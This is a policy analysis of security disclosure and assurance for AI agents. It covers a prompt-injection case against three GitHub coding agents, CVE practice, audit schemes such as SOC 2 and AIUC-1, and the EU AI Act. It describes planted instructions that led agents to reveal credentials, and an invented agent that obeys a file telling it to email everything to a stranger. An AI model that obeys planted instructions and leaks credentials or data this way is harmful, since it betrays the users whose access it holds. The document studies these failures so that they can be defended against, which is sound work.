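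The duration of a test matters most when testers find nothing. Two days of testing without a finding is much weaker evidence of security than two months, and a vendor that publishes only "no critical findings" leaves readers unable to tell how long the testers looked.

### Three bounties and no notice

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (April 2026), by the security researcher Aonan Guan, describes a flaw in three coding agents that work on GitHub. An outsider could plant instructions in text that an agent would read and get it to reveal credentials it could access. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

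| Vendor | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Closed the report, then reopened it; called the problem a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions |

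None of the three had issued a CVE or a public advisory when Lyons (2026) reported the story in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, and none answered her questions. Guan told her that some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out that it was vulnerable.

Anthropic did warn users in one place, the documentation page *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, which describes the tool as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for reviewing trusted changes. The page also recommends a setting that requires a project member to approve outside contributions before the tool runs. This disclosure is frank and useful for somebody installing the tool today, but it doesn't reach customers who installed it earlier, and it doesn't mention that a researcher had used the flaw to extract credentials.

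Customers who copied the page's example configuration run the latest code automatically, so they would have received the fix without knowing it. The flaw would have remained for customers who pin a particular version, a common precaution against malicious updates. The project has published no numbered releases, so it has no release notes to alert them.

The flaw may have exposed only a small number of customers, because GitHub by default withholds stored credentials when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project. Guan notes that only some projects override this default. But customers can't work out whether they were exposed unless they know about the flaw.

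A silent fix also leaves earlier damage in place. A stolen credential keeps working after the vendor repairs the agent, so the customer has to replace it and search its own logs for signs of theft, preferably before they expire. To do this, the customer needs the dates and versions affected and a list of the credentials the agent could reach.

Customers can't tell whether a silent fix is complete, either. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent kept the same tools and that Anthropic's still had more tools than a reviewer needs (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). He thinks the method still works in principle, but he was judging from the design and had not attempted a full attack after Anthropic's change. A customer who knew how limited the changes were could have removed the unneeded tools itself.

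### Whether CVEs suit model behavior

A CVE identifier gives everyone the same name for a flaw, and its record identifies the affected product. Organizations authorized to issue these identifiers, many of them vendors, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under the current version, they should disclose a flaw and give it an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. They can't refuse an identifier only because the technology is AI, and they should issue one when in doubt.

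By that standard, Anthropic's flaw should have received a CVE. Anthropic had rated it critical, and affected customers needed to update and replace credentials. But the standard is a recommendation, and this version took effect only in August 2026. Anthropic also could not issue its own identifiers until July 28, 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. It could still have obtained one from another issuer. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* already listed 27 CVEs connected with Anthropic by May 2026. If a vendor that cannot issue identifiers is unwilling to request one, a researcher can apply to MITRE, a nonprofit that issues them as a last resort.

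It is harder to say whether a model following a planted instruction counts as a vulnerability at all. Under the CVE rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, and a vendor could argue that a model trained to ignore planted instructions is that kind of imperfect defense.

This argument is weak when the harness gave the agent credentials or tools it didn't need. That flaw is in ordinary software, so it affects particular versions and another version could fix it. Most AI flaws seem to be of this type, since a working group that reported to the CVE Board found that most arise in applications rather than in models.

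A CVE identifier suits a specific software flaw much better than a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions. Retraining may halve the attack success rate and still not produce a version that could be called fixed. CVE rules assign one identifier to products that share flawed code and separate identifiers to products that don't, and it isn't obvious which rule applies to ten products built on the same model. Vendors would help buyers more by publishing a dated attack success rate and notifying them when it gets worse.

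Even the classification of prompt injection is unsettled. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which reproduces the standard catalog of software weaknesses, has an entry for prompt injection but notes that instructions planted in third-party content may belong under a different entry. A buyer who searches vulnerability records by the prompt injection category could miss many of the flaws that matter most for agents.

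Vendors' own policies further limit which flaws get CVEs. OpenAI (2025) generally issues them for software it distributes but not for flaws on its servers, and it excludes jailbreaks and other problems of model behavior. A flaw in a hosted agent would usually get no CVE. Microsoft likewise didn't issue one for the gap in Copilot's logs. A vendor that doesn't want to use CVEs for hosted products can still publish a dated notice with the same facts.

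GitHub won't pay for reports that only show someone steering its coding agent through text in a project. It will pay if the agent reaches a repository, credential or network resource outside its assigned project, or if its changes get into protected code without the required review. This is a sensible way to write bounty rules because it gives testers specific boundaries to try to cross. It is still unclear whether the agent's own credentials, which Guan extracted, count as outside the project.

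GitHub's justification is less convincing. Its *Raising the bar* places the security boundary at the user's decision to trust a piece of content. That is fair when a developer downloads and runs a stranger's program. But in the Copilot attack, the user couldn't see the planted text, and the other two agents could start work automatically when an outsider posted something.

### The argument for secrecy

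Vendors often decline to publish security details because attackers could use them. This argument holds only if the details help attackers, attackers don't already have them, and customers would gain little from them.

Some details help attackers. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too, so publishing the text of a successful attack could endanger several vendors' customers. But an attacker would probably gain little from a vendor's statement that it retested a fix in June, or that revocation takes up to five minutes.

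Attackers also often have more information than vendors assume. Eykholt and colleagues had the GitHub assistant's source code, but they say it only sped up their work and that a determined attacker could have inferred much the same by using the product. The assistant explained in detail why attacks had failed, and anyone could practice on their own project. Guan learned how GitHub filtered credentials by studying code that GitHub had distributed.

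AI is making such discoveries easier. Epoch AI found that the monthly number of published high- and critical-severity flaws rose to more than 3.5 times its previous record after Anthropic and OpenAI began using their models to find flaws in important software. This doesn't show that attackers have found the same flaws, and speakers at a CVE Program forum (2026) pointed out that disclosed flaws are increasing much faster than exploited ones. Still, a vendor can no longer assume that a flaw will stay hidden just because an expert would need weeks to find it.

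The same trend is the best argument for delaying publication. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws in other people's software to the maintainers, who had patched 629. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but publishing full details of all of them at once would put many users at risk. Withholding details until there is a fix is reasonable if the delay has a deadline.

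Customers benefit from disclosure, as the coding agents show, but they rarely need the attack itself. They need to know the affected versions, the dates, what an attacker could have reached and what to do now. A vendor can publish all of this without publishing the planted text. The argument for secrecy therefore justifies withholding working attacks and, for a limited time, unfixed flaws, but not staying silent about flaws the vendor has already fixed.

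### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs made the classic objection to secrecy in 1883, when he argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but replacing a whole design is slow and expensive.

An agent's permission architecture can meet this standard. If the mail service accepts only tokens limited to one recipient, an attacker who knows the rule still can't email anyone else. The vendor has to protect the tokens and signing keys, but can publish the design. If publishing the list of tools or the location of a check would make an agent unsafe, the check is probably too weak.

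The principle fits classifiers and trained models less well because they have no key for the vendor to replace after a breach. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through. Keeping the classifier secret slows such attacks but doesn't prevent them.

A vendor can also keep details secret now and still be held accountable for them later. For some findings it has not yet published, Anthropic lists a hash in a public ledger, so that anyone can check the text against it once it is published. An agent vendor could do the same with a full red-team report by publishing its hash on the day the testers deliver it. The hash would reveal later edits, but not whether the vendor had persuaded the testers to leave out a finding.

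### Which facts to give to whom

| Audience | Facts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Tools and default permissions; where each limit applies; revocation delays; scope and dates of tests; affected and fixed versions; what customers should do | Customers need these facts to act, and they give attackers little |
| Buyers, under a confidentiality agreement | The penetration-test summary with severity ratings; network diagrams; unfixed flaws that a customer can work around | A buyer can adjust its settings before a fix exists |
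| A regulator or trusted tester | Working attacks; classifiers and detection rules; source code; unfixed flaws with no workaround; records of incidents at other customers | These people need to check the vendor's work, and wider release would cause harm |

Vendors should move facts up the table, to a wider audience, as the risk falls. Once most customers have installed a fix, for example, the vendor can publish a flaw it had shown only to buyers. A confidentiality agreement stops buyers who receive the summary from warning other customers or discussing it with each other, and small customers may never receive it. The agreement should therefore cover the sensitive details but not the fact that a test took place.

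### What testers can establish with different access

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That an attack works, or that a setting doesn't do what its label promises | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a fixed limit |
| A test account with full logs | Which actions the agent took and under which identity, how quickly revocation works, and whether the logs match other records | Routes that no test used and no log covers |
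| Source code and configuration | Where each check sits, and whether any tool can avoid it | Whether customers are running the same version and settings |

An attacker needs only one working route, and may find it by patiently using the public product. A tester who wants to confirm that no such route exists has to check every possible one, and usually can't do so from outside. Secrecy about source code can therefore hinder the honest tester more than the attacker.

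Source code alone isn't enough to find every weakness, since some may come from how the vendor has set up its servers. Eykholt and colleagues discovered how poorly the products isolated their agents only after breaking into them. They tested a copy of the GitHub assistant outside the live service, which protected customers, but the live version may have had different settings. A vendor that provides a copy for testing should list how it differs from the live version.

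### Terms of service and legal protection

Many terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the software, and a vendor can close the account of anyone who does. These terms can keep testers from gathering important evidence like Guan's. GitHub first closed his report because it couldn't reproduce the problem and considered it a known issue. He got it reopened by reverse-engineering the agent and showing that it contained a filter designed to prevent this kind of leak.

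Disclosure rules can also delay publication. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential while it works on a fix and offers to agree on a timeline afterwards, but its policy sets no deadline for the fix. The CVE rules give researchers some leverage, because a vendor that issues CVEs must offer a way to request one without terms that would prevent publication of the record. If it doesn't, the researcher can go to another issuer.

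In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The department can change this policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing an account. Copyright law also has an exemption for good-faith security research, but in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new one for research into bias and other harmful behavior in AI models. It reasoned that the main obstacles came from the platforms' control over access, which a copyright exemption would not remove.

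A safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers promise not to take legal action against these researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters for agents because a convincing injection test looks like a real attack to the vendor's abuse detection. A useful policy would name the agent product, permit injection tests on the researcher's own accounts, and set a date after which the researcher may publish, even if the vendor has not finished a fix.

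A vendor's promises to researchers don't bind other companies, but an agent under test may send requests to a mail provider, shop or tool server run by a company that hasn't agreed to take part. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by connecting the agent only to accounts and servers they control, but then they can't test how it behaves with the outside services customers use.

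## Audit reports and certificates

A buyer who isn't allowed to test a vendor's live systems can ask for the opinion of an auditor who was allowed to. In the United States, that usually means a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, which a licensed accounting firm writes under the rules of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. The report is a long document, and its value depends on what it covers. It has no pass mark and nobody issues a certificate for it, though vendors often display SOC 2 as a badge.

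### How a SOC 2 examination works

The vendor's management first writes a description of its system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the vendor's controls satisfy a set of criteria. A control is anything the vendor relies on to prevent or catch a problem, such as a manager's approval before an engineer gets access to a database. An accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion. MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, explains that the vendor measures itself against the criteria and that the accountant must be independent of the vendor.

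The accountant aims for reasonable assurance that there is no material misstatement, according to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the US standard for this work. Reasonable assurance means high confidence but not certainty. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the report.

The criteria come from AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the other four categories. The criteria are broad. One requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, but leaves the method to the company. Each criterion comes with more detailed "points of focus." The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stresses that these are considerations that could apply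 to a company, not criteria it has to meet.

The company also sets part of the standard it is audited against. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the auditor judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". The company makes those commitments itself, so if a vendor never promised to limit whom its agent can email, the auditor has no such promise to check.

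A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, a Type 1 auditor might confirm that on June 30 the vendor had a procedure for removing former employees' access. A Type 2 auditor would also check whether the vendor followed it from January to June.

Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose 300 people left a large vendor during the audit period and six of them kept their access by mistake. An auditor who checks 25 of the 300 at random will miss all six about 59% of the time. For automated controls in ordinary software, auditors often test just one case of each kind, since the software will treat the next case the same way until somebody changes it. This works for a fixed rule in the harness, but not for a model, which may ignore a planted instruction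 once and follow it the next time.

An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control did not work as described. The auditor lists it but can still give a clean (or "unqualified") opinion if the problem was minor or another control made up for it. This is more lenient than the rule for policy P-7 in Zhao's email example, where one unapproved email contradicts the claim.

An auditor's tests can exclude two kinds of control, both covered in AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*. The vendor may "carve out" a subcontractor, such as its cloud host, and list the controls it assumes the subcontractor has. It may also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as telling the vendor when an employee leaves. For an agent product, the vendor could carve out the model's developer, which would leave much of the defense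 against prompt injection outside the auditor's tests.

### What a clean report would cover for an invented agent

FolderMail is an invented agent that reads a customer's folders and sends email. Suppose its vendor has a clean Type 2 report on security for January 1 to June 30, 2026. The report covers the controls of a typical software company and carves out the cloud host and the model's developer.

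| | Statement the report would support | Statement it would not touch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Only approved engineers can open the database that holds customers' tokens" | "FolderMail can email only people in your contact list" |
| Revocation | "We remove departing employees' access within one working day" | "FolderMail loses access to a mailbox within five minutes after you disconnect it" |
| Logging | "We log administrators' access to our servers and investigate alerts" | "Our log contains every email that FolderMail sends" |
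| Injection | "We scan our servers for known flaws every month and fix critical ones within 30 days" | "Planted instructions succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts" |

The supported statements are about the vendor's staff and servers, while the others are about what the agent does with the customer's access. Even the supported statements cover only those six months and carry only reasonable assurance, so they would not prove that no former employee ever kept access.

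The vendor could make the report more useful by having management state in its description that disconnecting a mailbox always triggers a revocation request, and list this as a control. The auditor would then have to test it. Buyers should therefore check the description for such controls.

The AICPA may soon push vendors in this direction. Its draft of new SOC 2 criteria adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, model monitoring and risks from automated decisions, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, although firms could adopt them earlier. If points of focus remain optional, a vendor could still get a clean report without measuring how often prompt injections succeed. The AICPA is also consulting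 on what a company's description of its system must contain, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). That may matter more for agents, because if vendors had to describe tools and default permissions, the auditor could check that description.

### "The vendor has SOC 2, so its agent is safe to connect"

This argument needs at least five premises, and a buyer can check each one:

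1. **The report covers the agent.** It may describe an older product from the same company, or a period that ended before the agent was launched.
2. **The vendor's controls address what can go wrong with an agent.** For FolderMail they mostly don't, as the table shows.
3. **The auditor would have found any control that failed.** Auditors catch widespread failures much more reliably than rare ones, because they work from samples.
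4. **Nothing important has changed since the period ended.** Agents get new models, tools and approval rules within months.
5. **The excluded subcontractors and the customer do their part.** The auditor has not tested whether they do.

A buyer can sometimes fill gaps in an audit report about coverage, later changes and subcontractors by asking for a newer report, a list of changes or the subcontractors' own reports. These documents don't remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling. Even a report without any of these gaps wouldn't show that the agent is safe, because an agent can misuse its access while every control works. Suppose a file in the customer's folder contains an instruction to send a copy of everything to a stranger, and FolderMail follows it. Every control in the report could still have worked perfectly, since the employee had permission to use the agent, the token was valid,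 an engineer had reviewed the code, and nobody had broken into a server.

When IBM's researchers broke into the GitHub assistant, its monitoring did not flag the agent's actions. An auditor could likewise have confirmed for a whole year that this monitoring worked as described.

SOC 2 reports test access management, change control and incident handling, all of which matter for agents. The Salesloft attacker stole working credentials from the vendor's own systems and didn't need to trick a model. A vendor that loses track of who can open its token database shouldn't hold tokens for anyone's mailbox. A clean Type 2 report is therefore useful evidence of how well the vendor protects credentials, but very weak evidence of how the agent behaves.

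Many vendors offer evidence about themselves but not about their agents. Most products in the AI Agent Index had a documented compliance standard, but Staufer and colleagues could document third-party testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. They found that vendors of office platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. For example, HubSpot's page for its Breeze agents lists SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA. GDPR and HIPAA are privacy laws, so a buyer can learn little from a badge with either name unless the vendor explains who checked its compliance and what they checked.

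### ISO/IEC 42001 and schemes for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard for organizations that develop or use AI. It covers how an organization sets its AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. An accredited certifier audits the organization and issues a certificate, which is normally valid for three years with yearly checks in between. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, the US accreditation body ANAB approved the first certifier for this standard only in September 2024.

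The standard's annex includes a control on logging, which requires the organization to decide when to keep event logs and to keep them at least while the system is in use. It doesn't require the log to contain every tool call, nor does it require a second writer. An organization can also leave out annex controls if it justifies this in its statement of applicability, which a buyer should request along with the certificate. A certified vendor has a process for deciding how much access its agents should have, but it may still have decided badly.

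The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, runs a program called STAR for AI, based on the group's AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of 243 control objectives. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, and the alliance publishes the answers in a free online registry. Buyers can use the registry to compare vendors before signing a confidentiality agreement, but the first-level answers are self-reported. The second level builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

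AIUC-1, a standard maintained by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to testing the agent itself. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes a detailed report.

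In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC teamed up on an AI assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing schemes. The pairing is sensible because SOC 2 examines the vendor's controls and AIUC-1 examines the agent's behavior.

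| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Are adversarial tests required? | How often | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A committee of the AICPA | No; penetration testing appears only in a point of focus | Usually every year | Nothing, unless the vendor also buys a SOC 3 report, a short public version |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A joint committee of two international standards bodies | No | A full audit every three years, with yearly checks | The certificate and its scope |
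| STAR for AI, first level | The Cloud Security Alliance | No; the company describes its own testing | Yearly update | The company's answers |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside contributors | Yes | Every quarter | The fact of certification; the detailed report goes to the vendor |

Vendors tend to announce an AIUC-1 certificate as an achievement. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), for example, relays the accounting software company's statement that it was the first platform of its kind to earn one. But passing a test doesn't reveal the attack success rate, and scenarios based on past incidents may have the weakness of a fixed test. A buyer should ask for the same details as with any published rate, above all whether the testers adapted their attacks to this agent.

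Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but AI models can change faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so an agent that always runs the newest Claude model could have switched models between two tests. The certificate should therefore name the model and safeguards that AIUC tested.

### Who pays the auditor

In nearly all these schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds many exceptions may lose the client to a firm that finds fewer. Professional independence rules forbid auditors from owning shares in a client, for example, but they can't stop the client from switching auditors.

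This creates a risk of adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to buy reassurance. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman tested this idea on the seals that websites displayed to look trustworthy. He looked up about half a million popular websites on SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited sites, downloaded their programs and submitted email addresses to see whether spam followed. SiteAdvisor rated about 2.5% of all the sites untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer.

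The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it wasn't just that large shops are more likely both to buy seals and to send unwanted email. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, did somewhat better than average, so strict requirements seem to matter more than having a seal.

The study is limited evidence about SOC 2. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and harmful downloads, so a site could deserve its seal and still get a bad rating. SOC 2 auditors also face more discipline than TRUSTe did, since they need a license, other accountants review their work, and they can be sued. So many business software companies now have a SOC 2 report that having one hardly distinguishes good vendors from bad ones. Adverse selection could instead occur in the choice of auditor, if weaker vendors seek out the least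 demanding firms. A researcher could check this by comparing later security incidents among the clients of different audit firms.

CPAs have warned that a push for "fast and easy" SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The journal also covers ethical risks from companies that sell compliance software, including conflicts of interest and referrals. Such a company may both collect the vendor's evidence and send clients to the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to question the evidence. The journal reports that the AICPA has issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements for accountants who review other firms' work.

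RISCPoint's press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) makes the harshest criticism, comparing the market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. That comparison is an opinion, and RISCPoint sells compliance services itself. The professional warnings deserve more weight, but they too describe a risk. None of this shows that a particular vendor's report is false or how many reports are unreliable.

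A buyer can check the audit firm as well as the report by confirming that the firm holds a license, looking up its latest peer review, and asking the vendor whether a compliance software company recommended the auditor. For an AIUC certificate, the buyer should also ask whether AIUC or its partners insure this agent, and for how much. AIUC runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an interest in selling insurance, but an insurer that pays for an agent's failures has a good reason to test the agent properly.

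### What an audit of agent permissions would need

An auditor could give an opinion on the agent itself under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. The US standards that SOC 2 auditors follow are based on it, as Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* explains. Before accepting an engagement, the auditor must establish, among other things, that the criteria are suitable and that the necessary evidence can be obtained.

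Suitable criteria are currently the harder requirement to meet. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, notes that auditors have no comprehensive framework for examining AI, which makes it hard to decide what to measure. It adds that the vendor first has to consider which risks it wants to guard against. A vendor that sets the criteria alone might choose ones it already meets.

ISAE 3000 lists five qualities that make criteria suitable. The table applies them to a possible criterion: "The agent loses access to a connected account within five minutes after the user disconnects it."

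| Quality | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The delay matters to buyers who decide whether to connect an account |
| Completeness | The criterion also covers sub-agents, scheduled jobs and tokens already issued |
| Reliability | It defines when the five minutes start and end, so that two auditors would get the same result |
| Neutrality | It applies to every service the agent connects to, not only the fastest |
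| Understandability | A buyer can tell what "loses access" means |

Zhao maps the parts of an auditable claim onto an assurance engagement: the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. The auditor would need records from outside the agent, which in the email example are the authorization server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. Such records often belong to customers, so the vendor would have to find several who agree to share them, or give the auditor test accounts. If important evidence is missing, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, much as Zhao's auditor would report "undecidable".

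Zhao does not address materiality, sampling or the auditor's independence, which a professional engagement would have to settle. Materiality is especially difficult because one unapproved email in 10,000 may look trivial in an opinion on a whole company's security, yet be serious for the client whose contract it sent to a journalist. The criteria should therefore state how many failures are tolerable, and the auditor should list every failure found. The auditor should also report prompt injection results separately for each version of the model and safeguards, because a single rate over six months could average a weak version with a strong one.

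US standards allow direct examinations, which would suit agents well. As MNCPA describes it, the accountant does the measuring and the company makes no assertion about the outcome. An auditor could run the timed revocation test in a fresh account and report the delays. Someone other than the company under examination can also hire the accountant, so a group of large customers could choose the auditor and share the cost, provided the vendor cooperates.

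Vendors could add criteria on agent permissions to an ordinary SOC 2 examination, so they don't have to wait for a new kind of report. The Cloud Security Alliance's illustrative report adds the alliance's own cloud security criteria in the same way.

### Which pages to read first

SOC 2 reports have no standard layout. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) notes that companies may present the required information in various formats. The sample in Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report for XYZ Company* (2026) opens with the auditor's report on page 2, followed by the description on page 8 and the tests on page 30. Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report* puts management's assertion first. A buyer of an agent should find these parts and read them in this order:

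1. **The auditor's opinion.** Check whether it is clean, whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, which categories it covers, and when the period ended.
2. **The boundaries of the system.** Search the description for the agent's name, the harness, the connectors and the place where the vendor stores tokens. If the agent isn't there, the rest of the report says little about it.
3. **The excluded subcontractors.** Look for the model's developer and the cloud host, and ask for their reports. Outside tool servers that customers choose may not appear at all.
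4. **The customer's controls.** Each one is a job for somebody on the buyer's staff, such as reviewing which accounts the agent can use.
5. **The tests and exceptions.** Start with controls on tokens, changes to the agent and logs. An auditor who inspected records or repeated a procedure has stronger evidence than one who mainly interviewed staff.
6. **Management's response to exceptions.** Strike Graph lists this as an optional last section. The auditor's opinion normally doesn't cover it, so the buyer should ask for proof of any fix that it promises.

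If the period covered by the audit report ended months ago, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The vendor writes this letter itself and no auditor checks it, so the buyer should ask for a dated list of changes to the agent's models, tools and default permissions.

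## What laws, standards and contracts require

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires every agent vendor to publish its tools, its revocation delay or the results of its injection tests. The EU comes closest, but its most relevant rules cover only certain agents and don't apply until December 2027. Until then, buyers will often get more disclosure through their contracts than the law requires.

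### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent that runs on another company's model is subject to two sets of rules. The model's developer is responsible for the model, and the agent's vendor (the "provider") for the agent. The organization that uses the agent (the "deployer") also has duties.

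Under the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk if its vendor intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Some AI in regulated products, such as safety components, is also high-risk. Broad permissions, such as being able to read every mailbox in a company and write to anyone, don't by themselves make an agent high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can open only one folder.

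General-purpose agents are harder to classify because customers can use them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an agent is high-risk if the vendor presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or advertising promote those uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says this standard may be hard to meet because many vendors advertise their products for work such as recruitment and legal research.

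The table applies the draft to versions of the agent that reads folders and sends email.

| How the vendor sells the agent | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only to summarize folders and email the summaries | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| To rank job applicants, with a manager approving each decision | High-risk | Human approval doesn't change the agent's purpose |
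| For "any office task", with hiring among the advertised examples and an exclusion in the terms of service | High-risk | The advertising outweighs the exclusion |
| As three linked agents that collect applications, score them and email rejections | High-risk | The three count as one system |
| Only to find duplicate applications and schedule interviews | Possibly exempt | The tasks are procedural and don't affect who gets the job |

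The European Commission's rule about linked agents, which mentions agents by name, prevents vendors from avoiding the law by splitting a task into parts that look harmless. Vendors can never claim the exemption in the last row for an agent that profiles people. To claim it for other agents, they must document their reasoning and register the agent in an EU database.

A customer can also take on the vendor's duties. If a company buys the first agent in the table and then uses it to rank applicants, the company has changed the agent's purpose and may legally become its provider.

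The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The Commission took comments on the draft until July 23, 2026, so the final text may differ.

### What vendors of high-risk agents will have to provide

Articles 12 to 15 of the act, available in the European Commission's online edition, cover much of what the email example showed a buyer needs to know.

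| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system can automatically record events throughout its life, including those relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation | Which fields an agent's log must contain, and whether anyone but the vendor keeps a record |
| 13, information for deployers | Instructions covering the system's purpose, capabilities, limitations, tested level of cybersecurity, planned changes and oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect its logs | Whether the vendor must list every tool and default permission |
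| 14, human oversight | People can override the system and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar | Whether stopping the agent also withdraws its tokens |
| 15, cybersecurity | The system resists outsiders' attempts to alter its behavior, where appropriate including inputs designed to make the model err | Which tests to run, and what failure rate is acceptable |

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for an agent that ranks applicants, so its vendor could argue that an entry reading "sent an email" is enough. Other articles require vendors and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least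 six months.

The stop requirement is more demanding. Khan found that all six frameworks he tested could let an action take effect after cancellation. A vendor whose high-risk agent did this would struggle to argue that its stop button halts the agent in a safe state. Article 14 also requires vendors to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on AI, which is relevant to the evidence on careless approvals.

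Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act together give deployers a good argument for demanding prompt injection test results. The vendor must state the level of cybersecurity it has tested and that deployers can expect, along with known circumstances that could reduce it. For an agent that reads outside content, those circumstances probably include instructions planted in that content. But the act doesn't prescribe a metric, so deployers may be unable to compare vendors' results.

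These instructions go to deployers, and the article doesn't require the vendor to publish them. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the vendor assesses its own compliance before selling the product.

### New dates and stronger powers

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said the main reasons were delays in the technical standards that vendors need and in the national arrangements for assessing compliance.

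A high-risk agent that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The rule doesn't mention model changes. If a vendor starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 and gives it a new model the following March, the vendor might call this a routine update, while a customer might argue that the agent now makes different decisions. A buyer who wants the act's protections should therefore put them in the contract. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

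The amendment also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises parts of the act. With some exceptions, the office has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. This would generally include OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents. The office can order vendors of these systems to provide access to them, explain how they work and keep relevant records. It can appoint independent experts, inspect business premises and fine companies that give it misleading information. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance.

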